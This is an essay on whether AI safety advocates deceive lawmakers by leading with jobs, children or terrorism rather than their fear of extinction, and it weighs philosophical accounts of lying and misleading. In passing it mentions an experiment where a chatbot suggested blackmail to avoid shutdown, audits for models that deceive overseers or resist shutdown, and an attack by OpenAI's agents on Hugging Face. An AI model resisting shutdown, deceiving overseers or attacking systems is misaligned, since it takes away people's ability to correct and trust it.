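The article describes a hypothetical family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about a new AI policy at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. His teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to drop out of college and work in construction. Sherman wants the movement to "run full speed ahead" towards people like them. He thinks the main task is to convince them that they can make a difference, not that superintelligence is bad.

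This points to an obstacle that Trippenbach and colleagues' three barriers leave out, which is that people may ignore extinction because they see nothing they can do about it. The father can speak against the data centre at a council meeting, and he may win, but no meeting in Ohio lets him vote against superintelligence. If this is why people ignore extinction, a better explanation of the danger won't help much. A small victory over something nearby might, although the father may do nothing further once the data centre is stopped.

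Sherman is open about what moves him. For him, jobs and children are a different place to start the same conversation.

### Symptoms of one disease

Alex McCoy makes a bolder claim. A former Marine and climate campaigner, he led the left-wing coalition of Humans First when the group launched in March 2026, while Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, led the conservative coalition. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money. Kremer has since become chair, and The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes Humans First as a conservative group, so it may no longer share McCoy's account of its purpose.

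McCoy told Transformer that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He said the protests that matter would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these issues "symptoms" and said the disease is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who are gathering enormous power in their companies. He thinks people who worry about extinction have been looking at the same disease from another angle.

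On this view, a parent, a warehouse worker and an AI researcher are all describing the same problem. The parent and the worker describe different harms it already causes, and the researcher describes the worst it could do. An organiser who talks to the parent about chatbots is therefore raising his own concern, not swapping it for another. Some people hold this view entirely for its own sake and don't need fear of extinction as a hidden motive. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, urges campaigners in *A Roadmap for Action* to help people connect the harms of AI with the unchecked power of Big Tech.

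A reader replied beneath the Transformer article that loss of control is not an extension of concentrated power, and certainly not of job losses.

If the public took over every AI company, with elected directors and open accounts, the engineers would still be using the same training methods, so a public laboratory could lose control of a system just as a private one could. If researchers instead found a way to make every AI obey its owner perfectly, loss of control would no longer be a danger, but the billionaires would have a tireless and obedient workforce, and McCoy would have more reason to worry. These are separate problems, and solving one could leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

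McCoy's argument is stronger if he means that concentrated power stops people from dealing with the danger. Executives who answer to nobody can keep building a risky system after most of the public has asked them to stop. An advocate who fears extinction can sincerely campaign against that kind of power, since it obstructs the law she wants. But if she says only that companies should be accountable, her listeners will not guess that she would be just as frightened of a fully accountable company building superintelligence with voters' approval.

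Another, slower danger is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence because AI takes over their roles in the economy and government, even if no system rebels. The reader denied that this follows from concentrated power but didn't say whether it follows from job loss. It seems likely that it could. Workers have bargaining power because they can strike and governments need their taxes, so people nobody needs to employ would have less of it. An advocate who mainly fears this future can much more credibly say she is giving her actual reason when she talks about work.

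Humans First also talked about extinction. Spitfire News attended a meeting the group held in a Manhattan church in March 2026. The subjects included surveillance and company money in politics, but Spitfire News also heard organisers suggest that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. McCoy told Transformer that people who care about the symptoms may also believe in Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

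### A way in, an alliance or a shared concern

Suppose the woman from the lawmaker's office goes to a meeting of parents who want to restrict chatbots for children. She is there because she fears extinction, but she speaks only about children, and everything she says is true. Whether the parents have reason to complain depends on why she came.

She may be using the parents' worry about chatbots in the hope that they will come to fear superintelligence, or at least support a law that guards against it. The sincerity objection is that the parents think she has come to help their children, when she would not be there if she had a quicker route to her own goal. Sherman's version is easier to defend because he plans to bring up extinction eventually, so his audience learns his motive. Trippenbach and colleagues need only the law to address extinction. They want campaigners to treat each harm as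 evidence that AI needs broader rules, but their plan could succeed without the parents ever hearing why it was designed.

She may be offering an alliance. She tells the parents that she is mainly worried about something else, that the same law would help with both, and that she would like to work together. The objection does not apply here, provided that she does tell them. In March 2026 faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures, progressive groups and prominent people in AI published a joint set of principles. Hardin (2026) announced them on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. A reader of such a list of signatories would not assume that they all had the same fear.

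McCoy's way of recruiting fits an alliance too. He wants a movement to put the people most affected at its centre because they are "the people that are going to fight the hardest", and he argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money without them. He is open about this being a practical reason. But allies need to agree on something. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the climate movement holds together despite its quarrels because its members all want to slow and reverse warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence don't yet share a goal like that.

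One group has at least published its goal. *Announcing Humans in Control* lists the principles that AI should help people rather than replace them, that companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and that nobody should build AI that people cannot control. The group ultimately wants an international agreement on the last principle. A volunteer who joins because she is worried about her job can therefore learn the campaign's aim, although the announcement addressed readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people already worry about extinction.

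Or the woman may have come to care about the children herself after months of listening to parents. She then has a *shared concern* and would support the restrictions even if AI could never escape control. Both of her reasons are real. The parents could still ask why she never mentioned her worry about losing control of AI, but they could not fairly say that she was pretending to care about the children.

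An advocate can easily believe she cares about the parents' concern when caring is useful to her, so her feelings at the meeting are weak evidence that she does. Her response when the two aims conflict is better evidence. If a lawmaker offered to drop the protections for children in return for stricter testing of the most powerful models, an advocate who had used the parents to gain access would be tempted to accept at once. An ally would owe the parents a conversation first, and someone who shared their concern would find the offer painful.

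### Training people to carry the message

Much of the public will hear these arguments from professional video creators. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* estimated that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about two hours of viewers' attention, and called this an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen then founded the Frame Fellowship, which trained its first creators in San Francisco between January and March 2026. Singh reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026) that 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces in eight weeks and got an estimated 7 million views. These figures measure output and reach but don't show what viewers did afterward.

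According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Frame required 60% of its fellows' work during the programme to deal with AI's effects on society, and a video about automation at work counted as much as one about catastrophe. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is mostly female, covers AI mainly through its effect on jobs. Veronica Hylak made videos about "AI psychosis", in which people lose touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots, and hundreds of people affected wrote to her. Michaël Trazzi organised a protest against the race to build more powerful AI.

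At the closing event, some of the advice contradicted Trippenbach and colleagues. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade Research, said he had learned to talk about AI by striking up conversations in bars, airports and taxis. He avoids technical terms but tells people "I think we might all die", and they ask to hear more. Singh told Transformer that he could explain the catastrophic threats to his parents. These anecdotes suggest that ordinary people can engage with the subject. They are weaker evidence that people will mobilise, since a stranger in a bar can be fascinated by the conversation and never think about it again.

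Drew Spartz, another speaker, described a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. So people who lead with the frightening reason are also drawn towards whatever gets attention.

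The fellows could hardly mistake the programme's purpose. Singh advertises it as a search for communicators in AI safety, and lists the Seismic Foundation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute among the organisations that later gave fellows money or contracts. Vin Sixsmith, who had won a place, named the groups presenting the programme and its partners when he appealed for living costs in *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship*. Some invitations were vaguer. *Find funding fast*, from the funding platform Manifund, sought creators for the second round who would educate the public about "AI and its societal and economic implications", a phrase broad enough to cover both extinction and electricity prices.

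That second round began in September 2026 with 14 fellows. Several are working with AI safety organisations, according to *Meet the Fellows*, and one is helping Humans in Control build a movement of parents, workers and veterans. Singh had earlier offered such organisations an "Amplifier" track, in which fellows would spread the organisations' own messages. This makes it more important for viewers to know who is behind a video.

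The Future of Life Institute, which funds creators separately, requires them to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". Frame's announcements of its two rounds include no such rule, though fellows may disclose their funding anyway. Even with disclosure, viewers may have to look up why the funder paid for the work. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* opens with the danger of uncontrollable AI and the risk of extinction, then lists a short series about AI and work among the projects it might support. A creator who applies will have read both, but someone watching the series may see only the institute's name.

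Sometimes a sponsor has a frightening reason for AI safety that the presenter does not share. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, paid for an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. Green told a newspaper that he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

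## The case for choosing among the reasons you hold

Green and his sponsor wanted the same episode for different reasons. A single advocate can also have several reasons for wanting a law. Many people who work with governments think it is acceptable for her to offer whichever reason suits the listener, as long as she believes it. Jimenez leans towards this view in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, her dialogue with Habryka, though she has doubts about it. Habryka accepts part of it.

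They were responding to Leahy and Alfour's essay. Jimenez had worked at Conjecture, Leahy and Alfour's company, for about half a year, and says she used to have "a very similar rant".

### What changed in Washington

Jimenez became more sympathetic to people working with government after she moved to Washington. She had heard second-hand of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously once they brought up existential risk. Other staffers told her the subject would be poorly received, though they cited no specific evidence. She says this did not change her view much, because she already assumed most people would find the idea weird.

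Her own difficulty in explaining AI takeover may have mattered more. An official who hears only half of the explanation may think it sounds like science fiction and not see how it relates to the bill he is considering. She doesn't conclude that candour fails, because she judges speaking up by whether it makes good decisions more likely later, and an awkward meeting might still do that. She also thinks that people in AI governance often overestimate how much honesty will hurt them.

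Habryka agreed that explaining is hard and often not worth the time. When he describes his work to contractors, some conclude that he runs a web start-up that is trying to maximise engagement. But he objects to people asking others not to mention their beliefs or their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many AI safety advocates come from. He would keep secrets from a dictatorship, or help a friend hide that he was gay from people who would be unreasonable about it. To justify such secrecy, an advocate has to expect the listener to do something quite unreasonable, even if she has already considered the listener's concerns and found them mistaken.

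A lawmaker who politely loses interest at the word "extinction" does not meet that standard. The advocate may decide that explaining her beliefs would waste the meeting, but this does not justify concealing them.

The staffers' advice also looks less reliable because a similar prediction failed in London. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes asking British parliamentarians to support a ControlAI statement whose first sentence mentions the risk of extinction. The staffers and MPs who saw it early on all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported it. She now asks how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and wants far more evidence before changing a message she cares about.

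The statement is easier to support than it sounds, because it attributes the warning to scientists and company heads and asks the government to keep a promise it has already made. A member of Parliament could sign it without thinking extinction likely. Washington may also differ from Parliament. But the people who knew Parliament best were wrong about what their colleagues would sign, and Jimenez's warnings came from the same kind of source.

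### Remits, employers and allies

Many advocates who lead with misuse aren't hiding a belief that everyone will die. Jimenez points out that plenty of people don't think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely, and says they shouldn't exaggerate either. Suppose an advocate puts the chance of extinction at 3% and the chance of a major AI-assisted terrorist attack at 20%. If she leads with the attack, the official correctly learns which she thinks is more likely. She might still care more about extinction because it would kill everyone, in which case he would not have understood her priorities.

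An official's job also limits which reasons he can use. In 2023 and 2024, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs had a subcommittee on emerging threats and spending oversight, where a witness could discuss terrorists or the government's own spending on AI and stay on topic. The full committee's March 2023 hearing, published as *Artificial Intelligence*, covered risks and opportunities in general and left more room for unusual concerns.

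García Martínez learned something similar when a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask what he could do about the problem. She now mentions practical next steps earlier in the conversation. British lawmakers often have only two to five staff, who hear about inadequate bus services as well as superintelligence. Her experience supports starting with something the official can act on, but not leaving out extinction, which she also discusses.

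Some advocates also speak for an employer whose staff disagree. A fellow in a senator's office has to present the senator's reasons, and a think tank's representative may be defending a bill that her colleagues support because of other fears. Outsiders often can't tell who believes what. Samin warned others in AI safety that people from Horizon, which places fellows in government, were not motivated by existential risk, then added that some readers had reported different experiences. Both accounts could be right if Horizon's people disagree among themselves. Soares considered whether SB 1047 barely alluded to extinction because that was what its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, wanted, but he suspected that the drafters were holding back.

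What an advocate says can also affect her allies. tlevin, who has helped allocate Open Philanthropy's money for AI governance, thinks the AI safety policy community relies too heavily on the idea of the Overton window and neglects the ways radical proposals can make an advocate's allies and ideas look bad. This is a better argument against radical demands than against frightening reasons. The woman who wants a testing law is making a moderate demand, even if the reason she gives is that AI might kill everyone.

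A law also needs support from people who will never share its author's main fear. Regulators will interpret it and later legislators will decide whether to repeal it, so it helps if they have their own reasons to support it. The Center for AI Safety recommends starting from values that nearly everyone holds, such as wanting medicines without unexpected side effects. It also suggests connecting a listener's worries about biased AI to the problem of getting AI systems to learn what people want them to learn. But its guide also encourages speakers to describe how they came to care about AI safety. An advocate who does both can begin with a shared reason and give her own within a minute or two.

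### What gets lost in the tone

Jimenez noticed that an advocate can choose true reasons and still give officials a poor sense of how worried she is. In her example, the advocate says that AI has immense potential and immense risks, that China might misuse it or it might get out of control, and that governments should balance innovation and safety. Nobody who heard this would guess that the speaker thinks everyone might die, though Jimenez wouldn't call it lying. She suspects that officials can end up mentioning catastrophic risk in press releases without taking a 10% chance of it seriously.

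She recognises that sounding grave can also get people ridiculed, so she would choose the tone to suit the aim. That seems right, because an official can vote for a modest audit requirement without being frightened, but he is unlikely to support halting an industry unless he thinks something terrible could happen.

Two people who run campaigns or policy organisations argue that too many officials remain at the first stage. The head of a think tank writes in *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable 5 model briefly got policymakers' attention, but that they were "still worried about the wrong risks". Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. He thinks policy organisations worry about respectability because they mistakenly believe their difficulty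 is persuading policymakers, when nobody has told these policymakers about the risk. Both writers have an interest in the answer, since they promote the outreach they recommend. But if they are right, an advocate who always starts from an official's existing worry and stops there will leave the official uninformed.

Habryka thinks the damage is greater when a whole field makes the same choice. He says that for about five years, people in AI governance were the loudest in urging others to say less about existential risk in public, because they feared looking like clowns. He says policy began to change in 2023, after others ignored them and published open letters. He also offers an alternative explanation, that nobody would have listened before ChatGPT. Jimenez doubts that people could have spoken up before then without the backlash they feared. But she is glad the Center for AI Safety spoke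 up in 2023, and thinks the governance people would not have gone first.

Neither account implies that an advocate does wrong by opening one meeting with the risk of terrorism. But if she also persuades her colleagues not to mention extinction anywhere else, nobody will find out whether officials have become ready to hear about it. Jimenez imagines people telling her that the movement needs a "portfolio" of blunt and discreet advocates, and she asks what the proportions should be.

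### One audit, three committees

Suppose the woman from the lawmaker's office is now promoting a bill that would require developers to let independent auditors test their most powerful models before release. Her group wants it mainly because auditors might catch a model that deceives its overseers or resists shutdown. Three committees have agreed to hear from her.

| Committee | What she says first | What auditors would check |
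|---|---|---|
| Defence | A hostile state could steal a powerful model, and a military system could act against orders | Protection from theft, and whether the model obeys its operators |
| Labour | Employers are using AI to choose whom to hire and dismiss without knowing how it decides | Errors and unfair treatment |
| Child safety | A chatbot could encourage a distressed teenager to harm himself | Behaviour in long conversations with minors |

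She believes all three reasons. At each meeting, she also says that developers can't reliably predict how their models will behave, and that an independent check before release would help. This is close to her actual reason, though listeners may still think only of faulty products.

García Martínez would accept much of this. She chooses explanations and examples to suit each listener, and has found that a lawmaker's background usually matters more than their party. But she warns that an advocate who changes her message to please someone will lose their trust, because the inconsistency will become obvious. If staff from the three committees compared notes, they would recognise one campaign with different examples because of the sentence the advocate repeated. Without it, they might wonder why she had seemed to be a defence hawk, a labour organiser and a child-safety campaigner in the same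 week.

The meeting with the labour committee is the awkward one. She has worried about stolen models for years, and her nephew spends his evenings talking to a chatbot, but she had never thought about hiring software until the committee invited her. She has since read two reports and agrees with them, so it counts as a secondary reason, although she has held it for only nine days. She could bring a union official who has dealt with the problem, or tell the committee that the union supports the bill on these grounds and that she finds them convincing. The philosopher John Rawls thought people could argue from premises they did not share if they were open about it, and she could likewise say openly that she borrowed this reason.

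The committee may also want to simplify the bill by removing the tests for deception and resistance to shutdown. García Martínez advises advocates to decide which parts of a policy are essential and which they can give up, and to make the essential ones clear. Those tests are essential to this woman's group. If the committee proposes removing them, she will have to object, and she won't be able to explain why by talking about hiring software.

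### Where choosing becomes hiding

Suppose the chair of the defence committee likes the bill and asks, "If we stopped anyone stealing these models, would that solve your problem?" Saying yes would be a lie. If she instead said, truthfully, that theft is a serious problem, he would probably take it as a yes.

He then asks what her group most wants. She can reply that they want to stop companies from building AI that nobody can control, and that she thinks the danger of theft justifies this bill anyway. That takes about ten seconds, while a full explanation would take much longer. A short meeting is therefore a fair excuse for not starting with the full explanation, but not for giving a different answer to a direct question.

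Jimenez suggests that people with links to effective altruism should be honest about them if asked and should not ask others to downplay them, but needn't bring them up. An advocate could treat her actual reason the same way. But the chair has to know what to ask, and someone who has never heard of superintelligence won't ask whether she is afraid of it. Waiting for him to ask starts to look like hiding if she can see that he thinks her group is interested only in theft, and that this belief will affect which tests he protects.

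*Adversarialness, honesty, attribution*, a reply to the dialogue, argues that advocates may keep thoughts and plans private, but that society should know who is behind what and what their general aims are. Her group could meet that standard with one sentence at the top of the handout it gives to every committee.

Asking other people to keep quiet is a clearer sign of hiding. A few people in AI governance told Jimenez that they would downplay their friendship with her if anyone asked how they knew each other, and asked her to do the same. They worked outside Washington and were not central to the field, but their request meant that an honest answer from her would look like a betrayal. The woman at the defence committee can test herself by imagining that a colleague mentions extinction to the chair. She might reasonably be annoyed that he has complicated the conversation, but if she is alarmed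 that the chair now knows, she was hiding it.

People on both sides of the argument have made tactical choices about what others should hear. Someone who had worked on ControlAI's campaign commented beneath the dialogue that people in Washington fairly often withheld information strategically or deliberately framed things in a misleading way. Habryka says Alfour himself once pressed LessWrong to delete criticism of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy harder. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different account.

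### Talking oneself into a convenient reason

The case for choosing depends on the advocate actually holding the reasons she chooses from. She can easily claim to hold a reason, and a listener can hardly check whether she does. She may also be mistaken about which reasons she holds.

Her nine-day-old worry about hiring software could grow for bad reasons. The labour committee likes her testimony, so her group sends her to talk to unions. She collects examples of software that treated applicants unfairly to use in her speeches, but nobody asks her for examples of software that worked well. Union members thank her, and her director is pleased. A year later she is certain that hiring software is a scandal. She has never broken the rule against saying anything false, because her beliefs changed along with her speeches.

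This can also happen to people who lead with extinction, since their friends and employers may reward them for being sure of it. But someone who changes her reasons to suit each audience has more opportunities to acquire a convenient belief.

She could guard against this by writing down her reasons, and how confident she is in each, before she knows which committees will hear the bill. She should be suspicious of any reason that first appears after the invitation. Soares suggests imagining that the whole world already considered the race to superintelligence suicidal. He bets that people who now lead with bioweapons would no longer call those the first priority. That would show that bioweapons are not their main concern, but they could still hold them as a secondary reason.

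We can learn more from what she does when a reason gets weaker. Suppose a careful study found that AI gave would-be terrorists very little help. If the evidence about terrorism was what convinced her, she would rely on it less and tell the officials she had already briefed. If it was mainly useful to her, she would be tempted to hunt for flaws in the study, or to switch to cyberattacks without saying why.

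Outsiders can't see her notes, but they can check her group's claims against what it does. If it claims to care about children for their own sake, they can ask whether it has ever spent money on a measure that would protect children but do nothing about superintelligence. The group could also publish its reasons in order of importance and give every committee the same list. She could still open with theft when meeting the defence committee, but the chair could look up which reasons the group ranked above it.

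## Whether leaving out the actual reason is dishonest

A published list of reasons helps only the people who look it up, and most lawmakers know an advocate only from what she tells them in person. Suppose the woman with the audit bill now wants a stronger law, one requiring companies to get a licence before training any model more powerful than today's. She has read *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and decides to base her case on AI's effect on work.

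She visits a state senator whose district has a large call centre. She tells him that its owner replaced 300 of the 400 staff with an AI system last year, that the supplier expects its next models to handle accounts and insurance claims too, and that licensing would slow things down while people find other jobs. Everything she says is true, and she thinks the argument is fair. But she came because she expects AI to kill everyone. She doesn't mention this and he doesn't ask, so he believes she came about jobs.

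Everything he now believes about the call centre is correct, but he is wrong about why she came. He could also reasonably but mistakenly conclude that unemployment is the worst that well-informed people expect from AI, because one of them has just spent half an hour telling him what worries her about it.

She has misled him by selection, that is, by choosing which true things to say. Psychologists call the active form *paltering* and have run experiments on how people judge it. Selection is a common way to deceive people. The blog post *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying* argues that even Infowars, a conspiracy site, seldom invents facts and mostly reports true ones while ignoring others that would put them in context. Few people would call Infowars honest for that. But anyone with half an hour has to leave out nearly everything, so leaving things out can't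 be wrong in itself.

### Lying and misleading

Many people think it is better to mislead someone than to lie to them, and others think this preference is badly mistaken. Both sides accept that there is a difference, as the philosopher Jennifer Saul notes in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012). According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sets aside the loose sense in which any intentional deception is a lie, and makes lying depend on what the speaker says. One of her examples is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If the relationship was over by then, the present tense made the sentence true, but it still suggested that there had never been one.

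A test from the philosopher Paul Grice helps tell the two apart. A speaker can take back something she merely suggested without contradicting herself. The woman could have finished her remarks about the call centre with "though jobs aren't the main reason I came", and the senator would have been surprised but not confused. If she had opened with "I came because of jobs", adding that would have contradicted it. She only suggested that jobs were her main reason, so in the strict sense she did not lie.

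It is harder to say whether this earns her any moral credit. Huete, who reviews the main positions, describes a long tradition on which it does, and counts St Athanasius among its adherents. In the usual story, pursuers who did not recognise him asked whether Athanasius was near, and he truthfully told them that Athanasius was not far away. The tradition also encouraged contrivances such as the Jesuit doctrine of equivocation, which Saul mentions in a note for the blogger Zeringue (2012). Under this doctrine, a priest could say "I am not a priest" as long as he silently added "of Apollo". Saul herself thinks that, very roughly, there is no general ethical difference between lying and misleading.

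Webber (2023) reports her reason, which is that the two forms of deception can have the same intent and the same result, and can use nearly the same means. Suppose a colleague of the woman's visits a second senator, gives the same speech, and adds that she came because of jobs. Both women want their senator to believe they came because of jobs, and both succeed. If the colleague did wrong, it is hard to see how the first woman avoided doing wrong by leaving out one sentence.

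The older view has some merit, though. If the first woman never says anything false, her senator can get at the truth by asking a direct question, and he can rely on her figures whatever he thinks of her motives. The second senator has no such assurance. But the first senator benefits only if he knows that she keeps to the rule and listens to her the way a lawyer listens to a hostile witness. Huete also discusses the idea that misleading is worse than lying. One could argue that it is, because the misled person draws the false conclusion himself, so the speaker has turned that person's own reasoning against him.

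All of this concerns people who try to mislead, and the woman may not have been trying. She talked about jobs because the senator cares about jobs, and perhaps she gave no thought to what he would conclude about her. One way to tell is whether her plan depends on his mistake. If he would support the licence just as readily knowing that she fears extinction, his false belief is a side effect. But if she kept quiet because she expected him to send her away if he knew, she needed him to hold that belief and can't plausibly claim she didn't intend it.

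### Whether an omission can be a lie

Leahy and Alfour reject the distinction, because they call predictably misleading silence lying even when the speaker means no harm. (Their argument about what it costs others to speak up would stand whatever one calls it.)

Several people who commented on Leahy and Alfour's essay objected to calling this sort of hiding a lie. A colleague of Paul Christiano's said that most people would not call it one, that it is certainly not a central example, and that using the label is an attempt to associate it with worse behaviour. Another commenter argued that the essay's accusation that tactical advocates were "lying for personal gain" was itself a lie by the essay's own definition, because it would predictably give people a false belief. Most readers would take it to mean that the advocates wanted something for themselves, when many of them may have wanted influence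 in order to prevent a catastrophe. Alfour admitted that he could have been clearer, but he still counted gaining something like money as personal gain, whatever the person means to do with it.

Eli Tyre, who now works for Palisade Research, agreed with almost all of the essay's content but disputed the framing. He was thinking of people in AI governance who argue for regulation by pointing to bioweapons and leave out their stranger-sounding beliefs. He drew the line at an advocate who, asked point-blank about an AI takeover, gives an answer that implies a lower risk than she privately believes in. He would consider that a lie. He guessed that many of these people would answer that way, though he had no specific evidence.

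Alfour later wrote a longer answer to his critics, which included the worst argument he had heard. Witnesses in court swear to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. One critic reasoned that if the oath needs to mention "the whole truth" separately, leaving things out can't be lying. The same critic planned to continue keeping their most relevant opinions private.

The objection is a little stronger than Alfour allows. Webber also treats the oath as a special context, which might affect how lying and misleading compare. But this doesn't help the woman much. Courts presumably ask for the whole truth because a witness who leaves out half of it can mislead a jury as badly as one who lies.

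Alfour defines lying as communicating "anti-information", meaning information that predictably makes people more wrong, either about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omission, misdirection and even accidents, such as a remark that people from another culture misunderstand. He accepts that some lies are justified, as when a murderer at the door asks where a friend is hiding, and that others are harmless, as in a bluffing game. He also thinks people may lie to protect their private lives from prying. He keeps the word "liar" for someone with a predictable pattern of lying. He argues that a sincere person can fit this pattern by joining a group that has ready answers to every doubt and repeating them.

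One reader asked who does the predicting. If the speaker does, nobody could lie by accident. If the listener does, he would expect the deception and discount it. If it takes someone who knows the true state of the world, nobody can apply the test. The reader suggested a jury of the speaker's peers as one option, and this seems the most workable because the jury could ask what someone in the speaker's position ought to have known. It would probably find against the woman, since she chose to argue from jobs for the effect on this senator, and any of her colleagues could have told her what he would conclude.

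Other readers thought the definition demanded too much. One invited people to list their five most controversial political views, since withholding them would be a lie by Alfour's standard. Another pointed out that people have limited time and hold information in confidence. Both objections are fair, but neither applies to the woman's meeting with the senator. Her fear of extinction is the reason for her visit, she hasn't promised anyone to keep it secret, and she could mention it in a sentence.

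Alfour and Saul disagree less than their different terms suggest. Alfour accepts that some lies are innocent or justified, so calling the woman's silence a lie doesn't by itself show that she did wrong. And if Saul is right that misleading is generally no better than lying, the woman can't excuse herself by saying that she only misled the senator. On either view, whether she did wrong depends in large part on whether the senator had a right to expect her to give the reason she left out.

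### When silence misleads

A listener learns something from silence only if he expected to hear something. If the senator thinks, before the meeting, that half of the people who lobby him about AI mainly fear extinction, and that nine in ten of those people would say so, his estimate that a visitor is one of them falls from 50% to about 9% when she doesn't mention it. If he thinks that only one in ten would say so, his estimate falls only to about 47%. The same words therefore mislead him far more about her reason if he expects candour.

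What a listener expects depends on the setting. People don't take a defence lawyer's closing speech for her private opinion, but a patient expects a doctor who recommends a scan to give the main reason for it. If she talks only about his bad back when she suspects a tumour, she has misled him, even though his back does hurt. A Times Higher Education reviewer of Saul's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said* wondered what marks a context as one in which people have implicitly promised to tell the truth, and thought Saul might have discussed this at more length.

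Whether an advocate is dishonest in leaving out her actual reason seems to depend partly on how she got the meeting and what the listener already knows about her. If the chair of a public hearing has told every witness to keep to employment, he won't infer much from her silence about extinction. If the senator opened a private meeting by asking what brought her, he was asking about her motives, and a speech about the call centre comes close to a false answer. An oil company's lobbyist can talk only about refinery jobs without deceiving anyone, because the senator knows the lobbyist represents an oil company. The advocate would be in the same position if her business card named a group that campaigns against human extinction. If it names something like a centre for responsible technology, the senator can learn her motive only from what she says.

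As more advocates leave extinction out of their arguments, lawmakers who notice will infer less from its absence, so each omission becomes less deceptive. But those lawmakers will also wonder whether people whose real concern is jobs, such as union organisers, are leaving something out.

### Reasons one accepts

Political philosophers have a related debate about whether citizens should offer one another only reasons they accept themselves. A *sincerity requirement* is a norm that citizens should either do this or say when they are arguing from premises they don't share. The question matters to these philosophers because people in a free society disagree about religion and morality but still have to live under the same laws.

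In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), John Rawls held that citizens who want to use the power of the state should sincerely believe that the reasons they offer are sufficient and reasonably think that others could accept them. He made an exception, which he called *reasoning from conjecture*, for people who openly argue from premises they don't share. For example, a secular citizen might try to show a religious neighbour that his own faith supports freedom of worship. She must say she doesn't believe the faith's teachings herself, and she must not use them to manipulate him.

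Micah Schwartzman defends a duty of sincerity in *The Sincerity of Public Reason*. One argument for such a duty is that public argument should help people find out which laws are justified, and it does this badly when speakers offer arguments they do not endorse.

The requirement is less demanding than it sounds, at least if it concerns only what justifies a law. The woman meets it if she thinks the job losses she expects would justify licensing even if AI could never escape control, and she need not tell the senator her motive. But she fails it if she thinks licensing is a clumsy way to protect call-centre staff and decent redundancy payments would do more. In that case she could still reason from conjecture, for example by telling him that she wouldn't ask for licensing on these grounds herself, but that he has promised voters to do whatever it takes to protect these jobs and licensing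 would help him keep that promise.

Someone could also reply that sincerity doesn't matter to the listener. A sound argument for licensing stays sound when a hypocrite makes it, and the senator has to judge the law. He can ask a labour economist to check the figures. Asking about motives may even do harm, because it lets people dismiss a good argument by finding fault with whoever made it.

That is right for arguments a listener can check in full, such as a geometry proof. The senator can check the 300 jobs, but he can't easily check whether the call centre is typical or what other dangers a well-informed person would have mentioned. For that he relies on the woman's judgement of what matters, and what she chose to tell him doesn't reflect it.

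He may also waste his time if he argues back. Yudkowsky's point in *Is That Your True Rejection?* about the critics who told Eric Drexler to get a doctorate applies here. The senator's staff could spend a month showing that most of the 300 people had found better work. The woman would still want the licence, and the staff could not have known that in advance.

In *Meta-Honesty*, which LessWrong's essay index *Honesty* dates to May 2018, Yudkowsky also proposes a rule for people who can't promise never to deceive anyone. He asks them not to lie where an unusually honest person would not, and to be completely honest when someone seriously asks in which circumstances they would lie or mislead. Under this rule the woman might be able to keep quiet about extinction. But if the senator asked whether she would ever let a lawmaker misunderstand why she had come, she would have to say yes.

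Zack Davis argued in a reply that firm rules about lying are less useful than they look, because people can deceive each other in many ways without stating a falsehood. The senator's meeting supports his argument, since the woman said nothing false and few senators would think to ask a question like that. Her group could answer it before anyone asks by stating on its website that its staff sometimes open a meeting with an issue that isn't their main concern.

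### Two checks for a message

An online discussion of integrity in AI safety in November 2025 produced two practical checks that an advocate can apply more quickly than a theory of deception. One participant claimed that people are more likely to meet deliberate deception in AI safety than in almost any comparable group, including political parties and religions, partly because its members are unusually good at planning how to change what others believe. Another, who had been around the community for ten years, did not think they had ever seen such planning. They worked for an organisation that explains AI to the public and policymakers, and wondered whether its methods counted.

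Those methods included many sessions in which staff explained the situation to volunteers, saw what confused them and adjusted the explanation. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* mentions similar help for other people, including test audiences for drafts of *AI 2027*. Palisade's staff also held about 65 sessions in 2025 to test their own explanations. They paid small groups of people, many of them college students, to listen and to interrupt when something seemed wrong or surprising. They noted what people misunderstood and tried a new version on the next group.

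This is testing for understanding, whereas someone testing for agreement keeps whichever version persuades the most people. Engagious (2026) is an example of the latter. It used dial tests, in which people typically turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting. In the first round, an argument about the men who run the AI companies was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the researchers replaced the references to Musk, Altman and Amodei with an account of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found a sizable persuasive effect.

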